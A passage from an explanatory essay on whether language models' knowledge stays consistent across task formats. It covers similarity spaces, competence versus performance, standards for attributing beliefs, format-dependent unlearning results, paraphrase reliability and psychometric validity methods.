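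In other failures, the prompt activated the heads of a different task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then ended with "Bluesmobile", the car from *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer was Dodge, its maker, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, so the examples fit two tasks.

A second test shows the ambiguity more clearly. The model saw that [2, 5] gives 2 and [4, 3] gives 4, and had to choose a number from a new list. The intended rule was to pick the even number. Accuracy was 94% when the examples allowed only that rule and 0% when they also allowed picking the first number. The first number was an equally good answer, so the 0% isn't evidence of an ordinary failure. As with "cat", "rat" and "meow", the model chose a different but reasonable reading of the question.

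### Changing the operation or changing the presentation

The two studies found overlaps of 73% and about 5%, but they made different comparisons, so the figures don't conflict. Yang and colleagues had the model produce a capital in both styles and changed how the prompt conveyed that operation. Elhelo and colleagues changed the operation from producing an answer to choosing or checking one. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the first comparison is closer to reliability and the second is closer to validity.

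An attention head that identifies the capital-city task is used for every country, so switching it off would harm many facts at once. The search by Elhelo and colleagues penalised such harm, so it would tend to leave these heads out. In Gemma 2 9B, the sets it found when sharing was allowed contained only neurons and no heads. A model could therefore use shared heads to identify the task and partly separate neurons to supply the fact.

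*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found signs of a similar mixture within the attention heads. It studied function vectors, which are combinations of head outputs that make a model perform a task when inserted into it. Function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal (they pointed in almost unrelated directions), even when both concerned the same concept. Other combinations of head outputs, which the paper calls concept vectors, were more stable across formats. So the parts of a model that drive its answer can depend on the format, while other parts represent the concept more consistently.

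Strengthening the heads that name the task could help show why a model gives a fact in one format but not in another. If the task is activated too weakly in the second format, this should bring the answer out. If facts are stored separately for each format and the model has no usable entry for the second, strengthening the heads should do little. Both research groups worked with Gemma 2 9B and with capital cities, so they already have most of what this experiment needs. It would have to use facts for which the model's answers differ between formats. Elhelo and colleagues filtered out these facts before their search.

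## What conflicting answers say about internal representations

Without experiments like that, a conflict between two answers can be interpreted in several ways, and researchers have defended four. Some infer that the answers don't come from a single body of knowledge. Others think that the model has the knowledge but that one of the tasks kept it from using it. A third view is that a model's answers are what it knows, so a wrong answer shows a gap in its knowledge. A fourth possibility is that the tasks measured different things.

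### No common core

Suresh and colleagues took GPT-3's conflicting maps as a sign that it may have no coherent conceptual "core". They argue that because its hidden states depend on the surrounding text, it is unclear whether a word has any meaning in the model apart from its context. They also argue that a new instruction could lead the model to organise the same concepts quite differently.

The premise is right, but the conclusion needs more support. Every hidden state could change with the instruction while the distances between them stayed the same. In the reverse-dictionary experiments of Xu and colleagues, the pattern of similarities stayed nearly the same when the examples in the prompt changed, but those experiments used only one task. The argument may also prove too much, since it would apply to people as well, whose brain activity presumably varies with context. The ablation experiments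 are better evidence for this reading, because partly separate neurons seemed to supply the same fact in different formats.

### Knowledge hidden by the task

Linguists distinguish between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does with it. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends that researchers make the same distinction for machines, as developmental psychologists do for infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support in a puppet show than at one resting on a surface. They expect unsupported objects to fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this when they handle toys.

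Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speaking English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn it.

Hu and Frank found that extra task demands generally hurt smaller models more than larger ones. They distinguish these demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder without adding a task demand, because handling them is part of arithmetic. Turning the sums into a story does add one, because the test then also measures reading.

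Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two more ways for a model to fail at something it can do. One is too little computation. They cite an experimental model that could repeat part of its internal processing before answering, as many times as the researchers allowed. In one question, someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to choose what that was. With the same parameters and the same question, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

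The other is interference. Small networks learning modular addition (clock arithmetic) formed a general method but still did badly on new sums until further training removed the answers they had memorised.

This reading can excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf reply that an obstacle counts as separate from the ability only if it arises in parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes. That is hard to check from answers alone, as one of their examples shows. On puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", models did well with the normal alphabet and worse when researchers shuffled it. Some researchers concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do poorly without tools. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet.

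This dispute should be testable. If counting is the problem, printing each letter's position in the prompt should restore most of the models' performance.

### Behaviour as competence

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between knowledge and performance for language models. People who stumble over a sentence with several nested clauses often understand it when they take more time, so the problem was their working memory rather than their grammar. Katzir asked GPT-3.5 about a sentence like this and then asked it to think longer. It still failed to understand the sentence, and Katzir concluded that its knowledge was at fault. Hu and Levy question the conclusions he draws from prompting.

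But asking a model to think longer doesn't give it more computation if it still replies at once. When researchers gave models more computation, through the repetitions in the glow-stick example or the filler text that Gekhman and colleagues inserted, the same models gave better answers. Some failures therefore come from limited processing, and Katzir's 2023 claim doesn't hold in general. It is still a useful warning. People also fail because they are tired or distracted, but this can't explain the failures of a model with fixed parameters. Anyone who thinks that a model contains more information than its answers show should be able to say what keeps that information out of the answers.

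Katzir mainly argued against the idea that language models are good theories of human language, which is a separate question from what one model knows. Chesi (2025), a later paper in that dispute, compares a trained model to an adult's mature competence, and the network's architecture to the device that lets a child acquire a language. Conflicting answers are evidence about the trained model, but much weaker evidence about what the same architecture could learn from other data.

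### Different tasks, different questions

Katzir also asked ChatGPT which of two English sentences was better. It chose the ungrammatical one, saying it was clearer and more informative. ChatGPT may have lacked the grammatical rule, or it may have judged the sentences on informativeness instead of grammar. The choice alone doesn't show which, because "better" can mean either more grammatical or more informative.

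Similarity is just as vague. Ku and colleagues call it "ambiguous by design", and people and models can judge different kinds of similarity, as they did with "cat", "rat" and "meow". The same paper describes two tests of GPT-4 for prejudice that gave conflicting results. When researchers asked directly whether women are poor at management, GPT-4 answered cautiously and advised against stereotypes. When they asked it to match words such as "home", "office", "salary" and "wedding" with either "Julia" or "Ben", it often gave the domestic words to Julia and the office words to Ben.

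These answers conflict only if both tasks measure what the model treats as true of women. The word task may reflect which words occur together in text, and someone can know a stereotype without believing it. The direct question may mostly measure how the model was trained to respond to sensitive topics. Ku and colleagues suggest that such training hides a model's real associations, which they report also affect its later decisions. If so, the word task detected associations that matter outside the task.

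This reading can also explain too much. If every task measured only itself, no answer would be evidence of what a model knows about alligators in general. Researchers can test the reading by specifying the comparison. If two tasks conflict because the model judges by kind in one and by size in the other, telling it to judge by size in both should bring its answers closer together.

### One similarity space or two

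A model whose knowledge is intact but badly expressed can give exactly the same answers as a model with no core of knowledge shared across tasks. Suppose a model uses a single set of internal distances, or similarity space, for every task. In this space, the snake is 2 units from the lizard and 3 from the saw, and the lizard is 4 from the saw. In triplet judgements the model picks the nearer option, so it matches the snake with the lizard.

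On the seven-point similarity scale, the model should rate the pairs 5, 4 and 3 (7 minus each distance). But it reads the scale backwards and answers 3, 4 and 5:

| Pair | Distance used for triplets | Rating given | Distance inferred from the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake, lizard | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| snake, saw | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| lizard, saw | 4 | 5 | 2 |

A researcher would infer from the ratings that the snake is closer to the saw than to the lizard, which is the opposite of the triplet result.

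A model could instead have two spaces, one with the distances in the second column for triplets and one with those in the last column for ratings. If it read the scale correctly, it would give the same answers as the other model in both tasks. Both sets of distances can be drawn as a triangle, so we can't tell the two models apart from the numbers alone.

Reversing the scale, so that 1 means extremely similar, would distinguish the one-space and two-space models. The one-space model already gives lower numbers to more similar pairs, so it would still answer 3, 4 and 5, and these ratings would now imply its true distances. The two-space model would adjust to the new labels and answer 5, 4 and 3, which imply the same odd distances as before. Questions with known answers would also help, since a model that rates the numbers 10 and 11 as less similar than 10 and 90 probably has trouble with the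 scale.

Real models may misuse a scale in messier ways, such as favouring certain numbers or giving higher ratings to common words, which new labels wouldn't fix. Researchers would then need to intervene on the hidden states. They could find the part that the triplet choices depend on, change it so that the snake moves towards the saw, and check whether the ratings change. The ratings would change in the one-space model, though still backwards, but not in the two-space model.

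The three-task study used one rating scale and a model whose internals outsiders couldn't alter, so it can't show which of these accounts is true of GPT-3. A model could also combine the two, with some parts that serve every task and others that serve only one. Having two spaces wouldn't in itself be a defect, because a model whose two spaces agreed would answer consistently. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method just because people don't use it, rather than judging it by whether it works in general.

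### Whether people are more consistent

The argument that language models lack a common core of knowledge depends on a contrast with people. Suresh and colleagues cite the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who showed in the 1970s that the same relations among concepts appear when people name things, sort them, list their features or judge their similarity. They also cite computer models of human memory, including work by Timothy Rogers, their senior author, and James McClelland, in which one core of knowledge serves many tasks and changes little with context. With such a core, someone who learned that caimans bite could use that fact at once in listing, rating or choosing. Suresh and colleagues add that stable concepts let people understand each other across cultures and centuries, which is why modern readers can still understand Homer.

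Their own data give this view some support. The ten people who rated pairs of reptiles and tools agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.98. Even if that figure describes the average of all ten, two individual raters would typically have correlated at about 0.83. So averaging didn't hide large disagreements between raters, at least for concepts this easy to tell apart.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with a fixed arrangement. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed an alternative to distances on a map. This contrast model adds up what two things share and subtracts what sets them apart:

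$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the features of $a$ and $b$, $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, $a$ can be more similar to $b$ than $b$ is to $a$.

The weights can also depend on the question. Suppose two famous countries share 10 features and differ in 8, while two obscure ones share 4 and differ in 3. If differences count half as much as shared features in a question about similarity, the famous pair scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the obscure pair 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. If the weights are reversed in a question about difference, the scores are 8 − 5 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1. The famous pair scores higher on both questions. A researcher who treated "different" as the opposite of "similar" would call these answers inconsistent, although they come from the same set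 of features.

Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in Context*, found that people reliably judged a target to be more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No map with fixed points can reproduce these judgments, because the target's distance to A would have to be smaller than itself.

Some effects of context are small, however. Tversky reported that changing one of three options can alter which of the other two people find more similar to a target. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this, by Evers and Lakens in 2014, with a "mixed" outcome. They found an average effect of 4.75%, but a third option can also draw choices away from the others without changing how similar anything seems. After they removed that influence, the effect was 0.41%, too small to distinguish from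 zero.

People's judgements also vary with context and task. Lawrence Barsalou argued in the 1980s that people's views of which members of a category are typical shift with context, and even within one person over time. Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan went further in 2015 and proposed that people construct every concept afresh each time, with no fixed core. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Choosing and pricing should reveal the same preference, much as triplets and ratings should reveal the same similarities.

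People and GPT-4 even share one kind of incoherence. The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1. More generally, for any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which judgements by people and by GPT-4 departed from such rules in systematic and similar ways.

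People aren't perfectly consistent either, so perfect consistency can't be a requirement for having concepts. This doesn't show that people are as inconsistent as GPT-3 was in the three-task study, and the difference is better understood as one of degree. Tversky's model also suggests how a concept could have a stable core and still be affected by context, because its features could stay the same while their weights change with the question. The same could be true of concepts in a language model.

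Measuring how much people and language models differ in degree requires testing them under comparable conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues (2022) in which people beat models at making verbs agree with their subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

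Researchers can also test people under the same limits that a task places on machines. Image-recognition systems, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently label some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels look absurd to people. But when Zhou and Firestone restricted people to a fixed list too, people chose the machines' labels more often than chance would predict, so part of the apparent difference in perception came from the task format.

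### What one result is worth

Millière and Rathkopf conclude that successes and failures are both "defeasible" evidence, meaning that further evidence can overturn the conclusions they support. How much one result should change our minds depends on the task. Suppose a model that knows a fact would fail to write it 40% of the time, and a model that doesn't know it would fail 99% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model knows the fact by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. This would lower the probability that the model knows the fact from 50% to 29%.

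If the model only has to choose between two answers, it might fail 5% of the time when it knows the fact and 50% of the time when it guesses. A failure then multiplies the odds that it knows the fact by 0.1, which lowers a 50% chance to 9%. Failing a demanding task is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact, weaker than failing an easy one.

A failure is also stronger evidence if the model succeeds at other questions of the same form. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that learned to judge whether two shapes touch or whether one encloses the other. All nine stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The form of the test can't easily explain this, because the networks had learned other problems in the same form.

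With the same invented rates, a correct written answer raises the chance that the model knows the fact from 50% to 98%, but a correct choice between two options raises it only to 66%. The written answer is strong evidence that the model can use the fact in writing, but much weaker evidence that it will recognise the fact in a list or use it in an argument.

A model can also succeed at a task through something other than the ability being tested. In experiments that Ku and colleagues describe, GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a list 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, probably because "30" is much more common in text. Someone who tested only lists of 30 would have credited GPT-4 with an ability to count that it largely lacked.

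### When a model has a belief

If no single answer is enough, we need some other standard for saying that a model believes something. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for one inside the model. With people, researchers can reward accurate forecasts so that honesty pays, but a model can't receive money and may not care about it. They propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards:

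- accuracy, which means that it is mostly right on settled matters that the model should have learned
- coherence, which means that it stays consistent when someone rewords, negates or combines statements
- uniformity, which means that researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers
- use, which means that the model relies on it when producing an answer

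High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a model's representation of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that could tell true statements from false ones more than 80% of the time. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes had found a property that correlated with truth in the original statements but wasn't truth. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, are also coherent.

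To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can change it and see whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way. For example, if a model represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as true and researchers push that representation towards "false", the model should stop recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this test is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change a hidden state for "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". A belief has no such fixed effect, because the answer also depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs would help a model deceive as well as inform, so a false answer doesn't necessarily indicate a false belief.

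By these standards, the evidence on conflicting answers is incomplete. The probes for emphasis and for facts such as the maker of the Volvo B58 met a standard of accuracy, but those studies didn't test whether the model used the representations they found. The ablation experiments did test use, but only for facts that the model got right in every format. Herrmann and Levinstein define uniformity by subject matter, and a similar standard for tasks would require the same representation to guide answers to open questions, multiple choice and verification. They mention weak evidence against uniformity even by their own definition, from a study in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negated statements.

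The standards are matters of degree, so researchers can attribute partial belief to a model. For example, a model that relied on its representation of a fact to answer open questions but not multiple-choice questions would partly meet the standard of use. Researchers could reasonably say that it knows the fact for the purpose of answering open questions, but leaving out that qualification would be misleading.

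### Facts that survive in another format

Unlearning is an attempt to remove chosen information from a trained model, for instance because it is private or dangerous. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested whether information removed in one format is still available in others. The targets were facts about 200 famous people, such as the writer Stephen King. The researchers measured how far each method reduced the probability of the right answer, as a percentage of its original value. These are the results for three of the methods on Llama 3 8B:

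| Test | Refusal training | Gradient ascent | Concept redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58% | 42% | 71% |
| Fill in the blank | 34% | 49% | 60% |
| Multiple choice | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| Answer spelled out by character | 19% | 15% | 29% |
| Direct question on unrelated facts | 48% | 8% | 3% |

Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions about a person, in this case Stephen King, with phrases such as "I don't know". It worked best on direct questions, which resemble the training examples, and barely worked on multiple-choice questions. It also reduced correct answers to unrelated questions by 48%, so the model had apparently learned to refuse questions in general more than it had forgotten King. This fits the idea that the knowledge remained and only the response to one format had changed.

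Gradient ascent trains the model to make text about the person less probable. It suppressed answers about equally well on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, both of which require the model to produce words that the training had made less likely. It was less effective when the answer was a letter such as "A" or a string of single characters. Ye and colleagues infer that the training suppressed particular tokens more than the knowledge behind them.

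Their own method, concept redirection, edits the model at an earlier point. They record the activity that the name "Stephen King" produces in one feed-forward layer, then change that layer's weights so that this activity leads to the hidden state for someone else, such as Donald Trump. The model should then answer questions about King with facts about Trump. A single edit at the name reduced correct answers in all four formats and had little effect on unrelated facts. This suggests that the formats share at least the step of recognising who the question is about, even if later steps differ.

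Redirection still had much less effect in multiple choice than in direct questions. Guessing explains part of that gap. Redirection lowered the probability from 71% to 54%. If the questions had four options, chance would be 25%, so redirection would have removed about 38% of the amount above chance, and refusal training would have removed about 9%. A single weakened entry for each fact could also explain some of what remained, so the results don't prove that the model had a separate copy of each fact for multiple choice.

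The explanation matters less than the result to someone trying to remove dangerous information. Ye and colleagues assumed a very weak attacker, who can't see inside the model and uses only simple questions in different formats. Refusal training cut the probability of a correct answer by more than half when the model was asked directly, but only from 71% to 67% when it was given a list of options. A developer who tested only direct questions would have missed how much this attacker could still learn.

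## How to test consistency across tasks

Testing several formats helps a developer only if they also measure how much the answers vary within each format. A model can answer a question correctly and then get a paraphrase of it wrong. A disagreement between two tasks is informative only if it is larger than the disagreement between two versions of the same task.

### How much answers vary within one task

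Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured the effect of wording on 13 models. They used GPT-4.1 mini to paraphrase questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics. They discarded any paraphrase that was too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks of its meaning. Human reviewers judged that 92% to 98% of about 1,250 question pairs had exactly the same meaning. The models always gave their most likely answer, so random sampling should explain little of the results that follow.

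Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. In up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases, at least two wordings led to different results. Both of these maximums come from the smallest Qwen model. For GPT-4.1, the first measure ranged from 3% to 14% across the four tests, and the second from 8% to 30%.

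Average accuracy hides inconsistency because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. On one factual test, Qwen3 1.7B's results with the original wordings were as accurate as its most common results, but the two differed on 23% of questions.

The factual tests graded each response as right, wrong or not attempted, so results can conflict even when none of them is right. Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 1% of the questions in the other factual test correctly, but its results conflicted in 47% of the sets. Most of those conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

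The researchers treat a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. That is plausible when a lucky guess is unlikely. But passing at least one test is easier than passing all of them, as with encoding and knowing a fact, and the difference grows with the number of wordings.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each. Scores fell significantly on the paraphrases, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. A stable ranking was easy to achieve because the models' average scores ranged from chance level to 87%. Some of the fall may come from flaws in the paraphrases, although the researchers checked them. The paraphrasing prompt included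 an instruction to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", which is risky in a benchmark where the task is to choose how a passage continues.

A map of concepts depends on individual answers, so a stable average or ranking is little comfort to someone making one. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, estimated how reliably a single prompt measures the difficulty of individual questions for a model. They combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options and treated the 16 versions as repeats of one measurement. A single version had a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model, so at least 35% of the variation between questions was noise from the choice of version. Averaging over $K$ versions raises a reliability of $\rho_1$ to

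$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

If a single version of the question has a reliability of 0.65, averaging four versions raises it to 0.88, and averaging all 16 raises it to 0.97. Averaging a few versions therefore removes much of the noise, provided that they all mean the same thing.

### When a small change alters the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average answer often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A researcher who used only one format could have mistaken its effect for a cultural leaning.

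In a second experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. For five of the six values, asking for reasons before the rating had a larger effect than changing the number of points on the scale. Reasoning first is arguably a different task, because it gives the model more computation and more text to draw on.

The same study tested an earlier finding, based on forced-choice questions, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues used a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added "No preference" as a middle option, it chose that option for every pair of countries.

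They conclude that a model largely constructs its answers in response to the format. But a neutral answer doesn't prove that the model has no leaning, because training on sensitive topics could produce the same answer, as it may have done when researchers asked GPT-4 about women and management. A forced choice doesn't prove that a leaning matters either, because a model can choose whether a caiman or a tortoise is more like an anvil without having a view on the matter. Since the two formats measure different things, a report on the model's values should include both answers.

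*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on choices with no right answer. The models chose between two numbers, two baby names or two invented cities, with 50 wordings of the question and every pair shown in both orders. The wording accounted for 1% to 20% of the variance in the choices, depending on the model and the kind of item, and the pair itself accounted for 3% to 42%. The remaining 51% to 92% came from random sampling and anything else the analysis left unexplained. In two of the 14 combinations of model and kind of item, the effect of wording was indistinguishable from chance.

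The order of the names sometimes had a large effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name listed first 82% of the time. A model with fixed preferences would do so exactly half the time, because each pair appears in both orders. Swapping the names therefore changed Haiku's choice at least 64% of the time. Averaging over both orders removes this bias from the final scores, but it also hides how few choices reflected a preference for either name.

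A language model wrote 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?", and one of them asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which name it "would put first". Gemini mostly chose the name that came first in the alphabet. The wording had turned a question about preference into a sorting task, which is why it had also produced the most consistent answers in an earlier round with numbers. Only 0.2% of the choices in that round conflicted with the best single ranking of the numbers, compared with a third when the question was which number the model would "personally fancy".

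Researchers therefore have to decide which differences are noise. Li and Ni suggest deciding before the analysis, by asking whether the reported result will name the feature. Nobody reports accuracy "with the third wording", so wordings are repeats and researchers can average over them. But papers do report accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt or with two, so those are separate questions. On one science test, Llama 3.2 3B led Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. The average of the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. (Presenting the examples as earlier turns in a conversation removed Llama's drop, so even "two examples" wasn't specific enough.)

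By this rule, elicitation tasks are separate questions. A researcher can average ratings over several wordings, and triplet judgements over several orders, but should average the ratings with the triplet judgements only after checking that they agree.

### Correcting for unreliability

Noise lowers the correlation between two tasks even if they measure the same thing. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904. If $r$ is the observed correlation and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the estimated correlation without noise is

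$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

Suppose a model rates the sizes of some animals and, in a separate task, judges which of two animals is larger, and the results of the two tasks correlate at 0.45. If the reliabilities of the two sets of results are 0.60 and 0.75, the correlation corrected for noise is 0.67, so noise explains a good part of the disagreement. If both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.47, and nearly all of the disagreement remains. The same observed correlation is therefore much stronger evidence of inconsistency in the second case.

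Researchers disagree about what reliability means for a model. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares correlations between questionnaire scales in people and in models. It corrects only the human correlations for measurement error, on the grounds that a model has no counterpart to measurement error across human subjects. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) corrects both the human and the model data. It splits the survey respondents into two halves and correlates the halves' averages, then does the same with a model's repeated answers to one prompt.

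The second approach is better for comparing tasks because a model's scores for individual items vary. But repeating one prompt captures only the randomness of sampling. Suppose a model's ratings have a reliability of 0.95 across repeated runs and 0.65 across wordings, and the same is true of its choices. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.45 gives 0.47 with the reliabilities across runs and 0.69 with those across wordings. Researchers who want to know whether two tasks agree regardless of wording need the reliabilities across wordings. If each score is an average over eight wordings, the formula should use the reliability of that average, which is higher than the reliability of a single wording.

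The correction can also produce impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1. This happened in 70 of 100 image classes when Li and Ni applied it separately to each class, using two measures of how hard images are for an image-recognition network to learn. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by such a small number inflates the result. If both reliabilities are 0.05, an observed correlation of 0.10 becomes 2.

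Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting any corrected correlation above 1 as 1.0. In a case like this, that would turn two nearly useless measurements into a finding of perfect agreement. Li and Ni instead correct the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and they divide by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. Schumacker also passes on the sounder advice that a corrected correlation isn't directly comparable with an uncorrected one and can't replace precise measurement.

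Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a model rates the animals and then compares them in the same conversation, it can copy its earlier mistakes, and the tasks will seem to agree more than they do. The formula is also meant for ordinary correlations, so it may not work for the Procrustes correlation between two maps. A simple alternative is to make two maps from separate halves of one task's answers. The agreement between them is roughly what to expect between tasks that draw on the same structure.

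### Separating the property from the task

A high correlation between two tasks can also mislead, because both may reflect something other than the property being measured. Campbell and Fiske argued that detecting this requires measuring at least two properties with at least two methods. Their multitrait-multimethod table shows the correlation between each pair of property-method combinations.

Suppose a model judges 40 animals on size and danger. In one task it rates each animal from 1 to 7, and in the other it chooses between two animals, so that an animal's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The animals include mosquitoes, which are small and dangerous, and cows, which are large and fairly harmless, so that size and danger are nearly unrelated. These invented results show a model whose answers depend mostly on the task:

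| | Size, rated | Danger, rated | Size, chosen | Danger, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, rated | (0.90) | | | |
| Danger, rated | **0.80** | (0.88) | | |
| Size, chosen | 0.25 | 0.15 | (0.86) | |
| Danger, chosen | 0.15 | 0.20 | **0.75** | (0.85) |

The reliabilities, in brackets, are all high. The two size scores should agree, but they correlate at only 0.25, and the two danger scores at only 0.20. The correlations in bold, between different properties measured by the same task, are far higher. Perhaps the model gives higher ratings to animals with common names whatever the question is, and picks the name that comes first in the alphabet when it has to choose. If the properties determined the answers, the two scores for each property would correlate highly and the correlations in bold would be low.

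A belief that large animals are dangerous can't be the main explanation for the 0.80, although it could look that way from the ratings alone. Such a belief should also make rated size correlate with chosen danger, but that correlation is only 0.15. Noise doesn't explain the low correlation of 0.25, because correcting for unreliability raises it only to 0.28.

Campbell and Fiske check such a table in four ways. Scores for the same property from different tasks should correlate well. They should correlate better than scores that share neither property nor task, and better than scores that share only the task. Finally, the properties should be related to one another in the same way in every task. The first check tests what they call convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity.

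Many of the real tables they collected failed. In a study of drives in animals, two measures of hunger, one from an obstruction box and one from an activity wheel, correlated at 0.48. Hunger and thirst, both measured with the wheel, correlated at 0.87, which was about as high as the reliability of either measure. The wheel evidently measured how active an animal was more than how hungry or thirsty it was.

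Another of Campbell and Fiske's examples covers mechanical and electrical knowledge, each tested with verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, 61% of the systematic variance was common to all four scores, about 21% came from the form of the questions and only about 11% from their content. They point out that the common part could be practical knowledge or skill at multiple-choice tests, since both forms used multiple choice, and the table can't show which. Similarly, most tasks for language models require the model to read an instruction and give an answer in a permitted form, so two tasks may agree partly because they share these demands.

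Researchers have begun to use these tables for language models. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes them as a general framework and gives the example of a model that seems to understand Bengali idioms when the questions are in English but not when they are in Bengali. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is a lack of convergent validity, because two measures of the same ability disagree, although the paper calls it a lack of discriminant validity. Weak reading of Bengali could explain the disagreement.

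*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares two personality questionnaires that models filled in about themselves. Since both are self-reports, agreement between them would be close to the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum. The study also compares self-reports with ratings of what the models wrote in response to other prompts. This is a harder test, and it revealed a gap. The ratings come mainly from humans, because language models acting as judges might share biases with the models they judge. The study calculates correlations across only 25 models, so an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with true values from about 0 to 0.69. Using many items within one model, as in the example with animals, avoids this problem.

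### A procedure for testing a model

The following steps put these ideas in order, with the animals as the example.

1. Name the knowledge claimed. "The model understands animals" is too vague to fail a test. "The model has an ordering of these 40 animals by adult body weight and uses it both to rate and to choose" could turn out to be false. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, shows what can happen without this step. Several benchmarks test whether a system can tell which expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" may do. They define this ability differently, and they rank models differently, so it is unclear what a good score on one of them implies. The claim should also name a second property, such as danger, that the tasks ought to distinguish from the first.

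2. Use the same items in every task. All 40 animals should appear in both tasks under the same names, and both tasks should specify the same basis for comparison. If the ratings are about "size" and the choices are about weight, a giraffe could change places with a hippopotamus without any inconsistency. Forty animals make 780 pairs, few enough to ask about all of them.

3. Check that the model can do each task. The researcher needs questions in the same form whose answers the model almost certainly knows, such as which of two numbers is larger, or where 5 and 95 belong on a seven-point scale from 1 to 100. Reversing the scale shows whether the model is reading the labels. Answers that break the required format should go into a separate count, not into the errors. If the model fails these checks, as FLAN-UL2 probably would have with triplets, its answers about animals in that task aren't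 evidence for or against the claim.

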